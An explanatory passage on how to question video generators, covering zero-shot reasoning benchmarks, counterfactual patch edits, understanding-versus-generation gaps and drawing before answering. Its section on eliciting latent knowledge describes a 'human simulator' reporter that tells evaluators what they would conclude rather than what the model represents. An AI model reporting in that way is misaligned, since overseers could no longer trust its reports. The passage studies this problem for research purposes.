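We can also ask a question by giving the generator a picture and an instruction. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a first frame and a written task, and treated the eight-second video it generated as the answer. In some tasks the answer was an event, such as a red circle moving through a maze to a green one. In others it was a visual code, such as a different flat colour covering each object. We could ask about the key in the same way, with the instruction "a green light appears above any player who holds a key".

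Researchers at Google DeepMind tested Veo 3 on 62 tasks, 12 times each, and judged the videos themselves. They counted any success rate above zero as a sign that the model had the ability, and a rate near one as a sign that it was reliable. On seven further tasks, they measured performance over up to ten attempts. Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of five-by-five mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier.

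A score over ten attempts can be much higher than the score for one. If all the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent, a 14 per cent chance of success per attempt would be enough:

$$1 - (1 - 0.14)^{10} \approx 0.78$$

The chance per attempt could be higher if some mazes were much easier than others. Allowing ten attempts makes sense for mazes because anyone can check whether a path crosses a wall and discard the failures. Nobody can check an answer about the key this way. Ten coin flips would give the right yes-or-no answer at least once 99.9 per cent of the time, but we wouldn't know which flip to believe.

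Counting has the same problem to a lesser degree. Veo 3 had to line up all the animals in pictures that contained one to nine of them, and it produced the right number within ten attempts for up to 93 per cent of the pictures. Ten random guesses from one to nine would include the right number 69 per cent of the time.

Some of the answers probably didn't come from the video generator, Veo 3. Google's service passes each instruction through a language model that rewrites it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this model is the likely source of the solved Sudoku puzzles. They treated the rewriter and the generator as one system. They also found that a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve mazes, symmetry puzzles or robot navigation tasks from the picture, so the generator likely contributed to those answers. Gemini did beat Veo 3 on small mazes when it received them as text,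 so the form of the question affects both kinds of system. Wording also affects the results. On symmetry puzzles with random patterns, the best instruction scored 64 percentage points higher than the worst on a single attempt.

*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Veo 3 on problems from 12 areas, with six attempts at each, and concluded that it was "not yet reliable" as a reasoner by itself. Veo 3 could follow a short path with few branches, but on longer ones it took wrong turns and jumped between places. When asked to pick up a printer and move it, it sometimes made a printer appear. The two papers disagree more about the standard for success than about the videos. An occasional success shows that the system can produce a solution, but someone who needs an answer wants to know how likely the next video is to be right.

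### A right ending by impossible moves

A video may also end correctly after breaking the rules on the way. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies a score for reaching the goal by a score for following the rules. A video in which almost nothing moves gets a low mark because it doesn't reach the goal, even though it breaks few rules. A video in which the puzzle pieces jump into place also gets a low mark, because it reaches the goal by breaking the rules.

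Across 27 kinds of task, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 came first with 51.0 out of 100, and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. The researchers had kept only tasks that, in a trial, at least one leading generator solved and at least one failed, so the scores compare generators on borderline tasks and don't estimate how many visual problems a generator can solve in general.

Picture quality is again a poor guide to whether a generator gets the right answer. *ViGoR-Bench* reports that the video generator Kling 1.6 scored 77.0 per cent for visual quality and 1.6 per cent for reaching the right result. *WorldReasonBench* (2026), which scores generated futures by asking questions about them, found that every generator it tested had difficulty with logic.

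Training on the puzzles helps a great deal if the training method suits the task. In *ViDecide*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) count a solution only if it reaches the goal and every move is legal. Ordinary fine-tuning on expert solutions gave an average success rate of 23.3 per cent over four sets of puzzles and robot tasks, while their method reached 83.8 per cent. Their method generates the video one segment at a time, so each move depends on the position before it, and it learns to produce a special final frame when the puzzle is finished.

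They also trained the network more often on very noisy clips, where it has to infer the next move from the rules and the earlier frames. A slightly noisy clip already shows the move, so the network only has to sharpen the picture. On the robot tasks, this change raised success from 33.3 to 73.9 per cent. The result fits the earlier calculation for the chest, in which ignoring the key adds less to a generator's error once the partly denoised clip shows which way the lid is moving.

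These successes are evidence that a video generator can learn to update a state, but not that it knew the rules beforehand. For some games, the training set contained 10,000 puzzles. The trained models also solved larger puzzles and unfamiliar layouts, so they had learned more than the solutions they had seen.

*Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) argues that a generator works out its answer over the denoising steps, rather than frame by frame in what Wiedemer and colleagues call a "chain of frames", by analogy with language models that write out their working. Disrupting particular denoising steps did much more damage than disrupting particular frames, and the early steps often contained several possible paths at once. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) found that the route through a maze is fixed within the first few denoising steps, after which only visual details change. Generating many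 rough candidates is therefore a better use of computing power than refining each one.

*Demystifying Video Reasoning* reports that generators sometimes correct early mistakes during denoising, whereas He and colleagues found that later steps mainly refine the first guess. Either way, the film of the circle moving through the maze shows the solution but not how the network arrived at it. A film of a player searching their pockets and finding a key would be equally weak evidence of how the generator determined that the player had one.

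### Nudging one patch and watching the rest

One edit in *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (Bear and colleagues, 2023) adds a small artificial mark to a frame of a film, and the predictor then generates the next frame. If the mark is on a moving car, it should reappear further along the road. The distance it has moved gives the *optical flow*, which is how far each point of the picture moves between frames. If the mark disappears, something has probably covered that part of the car.

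The 2023 predictor produced an average of the possible next frames, which blurred the mark. Ψ doesn't need to draw the next frame at all. Kotar and colleagues run it on the original frame $f_0$ and on a version $\tilde f_0$ with a mark on patch $i$, giving it some patches $f_1^R$ of the real next frame both times. They then find the patch $j$ whose predicted probabilities changed most:

$$j^*(i) = \underset{j}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\Psi_j[\tilde f_0, f_1^R]\,,\ \Psi_j[f_0, f_1^R]\big)$$

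The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. On a standard set of real videos, Ψ had an average tracking error of 11.2 without being trained on examples of flow, compared with 20.2 for SEA-RAFT, a network trained specifically to measure flow.

To find the outline of an object, the researchers copy a patch of it into a new position in the next frame and let Ψ complete the picture. If they move a patch of a cup, the rest of the cup should move too. To measure depth, they ask for the view from a camera shifted slightly to one side, where near things move further than distant ones. If shifting the camera by $b$ moves a point in the picture by $d$, the point's relative depth is $b/d$.

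Both of these procedures used SEA-RAFT to measure the movement, so Ψ did not produce the answers alone. But SEA-RAFT only compares two pictures, and Ψ generated the second one, so the information about which points belong together, or how far away they are, must have come from Ψ. This is better evidence about the generator than a large trained read-out could give.

However, things that move together aren't always one object, and their moving together doesn't show what causes the movement. Suppose we copy a patch of a player's shadow to the left. In recordings a shadow moves when its owner does, so a good predictor will probably move the player as well, even though pushing on a real shadow wouldn't move the player. Kotar and colleagues describe the edit as an intervention, but they also say that the model treats the patches it receives as observed evidence. The edit is an intervention on the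 predictor's input, not in the world of the film.

The method works most easily for things in view. We can't nudge a key in a player's pocket, but we could go back to the frame in which the player picked it up, paint out the key, and see whether the prediction for the lid changes. As a control, we would paint out a vase of the same size. If the prediction changed only when we removed the key, it would depend on evidence of the pick-up. We couldn't run this test on Ψ after a ten-second walk, because its training sequences cover at most four seconds.

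### A reporter that may describe the viewer

The most direct way to get answers in words is to train a second network, a *reporter*, on the generator's activations. The linear probes that detected impossible events in video generators are very simple reporters. A larger reporter could answer many kinds of questions, but training one raises the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021.

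"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a vault that protects a diamond and a network that predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The footage would look normal, but the predictor may still represent the theft, because the theft affects what happens later. We train a reporter to answer whether the diamond is still there, using cases in which people have watched the footage and answered the same question.

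Two very different reporters could do well in this training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes both under their original names. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor represents, while a *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence they can see. The two agree whenever people judge the footage correctly but disagree about the stolen diamond, which is the case we care about.

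In the chest game, suppose viewers label 1,000 clips by whether the player has the key. In five of them, a pickpocket in the background takes the key too quickly for any viewer to notice, but the generator represents the theft and keeps the lid shut. For those five clips, a direct translator correctly outputs that the player has no key, and training counts each answer as an error, while a human simulator matches all 1,000 labels. If we remove the five clips, both reporters have perfect scores, and the labels give no reason to prefer either.

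This is easy to solve in a hand-written game, because we can take the labels from the variable `has_key` instead of from viewers. The human simulator would then get the five clips wrong. Real footage has no such variable, so the problem is most serious for generators trained on it. Even with correct labels, a powerful reporter, such as a large probe, might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the generator.

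One response is to do without labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites work from 2022 that found directions in language models' activations corresponding to whether a statement is true, without using any examples marked true or false. However, this kind of search doesn't show what the direction it finds represents. A network trained on human writing may also represent what people would believe, and the search could find that instead.

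*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a language model under many levels of oversight. The model learns which answers would satisfy evaluators of differing quality, and is then told to answer for an ideal evaluator. For the chest, we might collect labels from people who saw the clip once, people who could pause it, and people with a second camera, and tell the reporter which group each label came from. We would then ask it for the label that someone who had seen everything would give.

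This would work if the reporter learned that better evaluators come closer to the facts. But it might learn to imitate increasingly careful viewers, and its ideal viewer might study every frame and still not know what happened behind a wall. No training example can rule this out, because no one can supply the ideal evaluator's labels. A hand-written game would again allow a fair test, since we could hide `has_key` during training and use it to check the answers afterwards.

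### Drawing an answer and saying it

A system that both generates and answers questions may still need a separate reporter, because it may generate well without answering well. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that generative models acquire the ability to produce things more readily than the ability to understand them, whereas people usually find producing harder. One of its tests compared how well a model produced an answer with how well it picked the right answer from a list. The claim was relative to people, meaning that a model that writes or draws as well as an expert understands less than an expert would.

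Newer systems often fail in the other direction. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, wrote 646 questions that a model can answer in words or with a picture. For example, a model shown three ducks and two birds might have to swap the numbers, either by writing "two ducks and three birds" or by drawing them. All 11 models that produce both text and images did better in words than in pictures on world knowledge and reasoning questions. This doesn't refute the older hypothesis, because people also find it easier to name a novelist than to draw one.

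The more useful comparison is how often a model gets the same question right both in writing and by drawing. These are the results for Bagel, an open model. The last column is the product of the first two, the share we would expect to be right both ways if the written and drawn answers came from unrelated systems.

| Type of question | Right in words | Right in pictures | Right both ways | Expected if unrelated |
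|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 88.2% | 58.5% | 52.2% | 51.6% |
| Following instructions | 59.2% | 75.7% | 46.4% | 44.8% |
| Reasoning | 35.7% | 5.4% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Numbers | 17.0% | 8.4% | 2.4% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are close together. Even unrelated systems would tend to succeed on the same easy questions, so if Bagel's words and pictures drew on the same knowledge, we would expect a clearly larger overlap. Scores in the last two rows are too low to leave much room for a larger overlap, but the first two rows have plenty of room.

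Wang and colleagues also taught combined models new facts, or replaced old ones, using only written answers or only pictures, and then tested the models in both formats. The training often had little effect on the format it hadn't used, where outdated facts tended to survive. In such a system, a correct written answer about the key would be poor evidence that the part that draws the lid has the same information.

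One possible explanation is the design of these systems. According to *GIR-Bench* (2025), many of them, including Bagel, connect a capable language model to a separate image generator through a link that carries limited information. The language model may therefore have the necessary knowledge but fail to pass it on. *GIR-Bench* also attributes the problem to the training data, which pair finished pictures with descriptions and rarely show the steps between an instruction and a picture.

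### Imagining first

A combined system could still use its generator to answer a question by drawing what would happen and then looking at the drawing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FlowBench* with PSI-0.6, a model that handles both language and pictures. Each question shows a scene, describes how one object moves, and asks about the result, such as which marked objects would then be closest to it. PSI-0.6 first predicted the optical flow, then drew the scene after the movement, and answered from its drawing.

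| How PSI-0.6 answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| After drawing the result | 50.7% |
| Directly, same model | 55.7% |
| Directly, in a version trained for direct answers | 73.1% |
| Guessing | 35.8% |

The model answered less accurately when it drew an image first. Accuracy fell most, by 18.2 points, on questions about counting nearby objects, and didn't fall on questions about left and right. In one drawing, the coloured dot that identified a rubbish bin was missing, so the model could no longer tell which object the question meant. The most accurate answers came from the version that skipped the drawing, so their accuracy isn't evidence that the model can generate the scene correctly.

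Liu and colleagues expect drawing to help once the pictures keep such details. Their evidence is that strong models usually do better when they see the real outcome. On photographs of robots moving objects, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lost 3.1 points when it had to imagine the result instead of seeing it, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on a low-effort setting, lost 5.0. But the test of PSI-0.6 used simulated rooms, where seeing the true outcome lowered the scores of all the commercial models. These models had trouble judging distances in the picture. Even a perfect drawing might therefore have helped PSI-0.6 less than the researchers hope.

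A system can also do well on the questions about photographs without producing a picture. GPT-6 Astra answered 89.9 per cent of those questions correctly on its highest setting, compared with 77.2 per cent for people. People often answered as if the object hadn't moved. They were right on 84 per cent of questions where the movement made no difference, but only 68.5 per cent of those where it changed the answer.

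Even if drawing first did improve a system's answers, the drawing itself might not be the cause. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a coherent but unsupported video can make a later answer look well grounded. It cites a benchmark on which answers became more accurate while the frames leading up to them remained inconsistent. The improvement could have come from the extra time spent generating or from the language model's knowledge.

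Swapping the videos would distinguish these explanations. We would ask a combined system whether the chest opens for a player without the key, and let it generate a clip before answering. We would then replace its clip with one in which the lid does the opposite, change nothing else, and ask again. If the answer changed with the clip, the system was relying on the video. Otherwise, the answer came from somewhere else and the clip only illustrated it.
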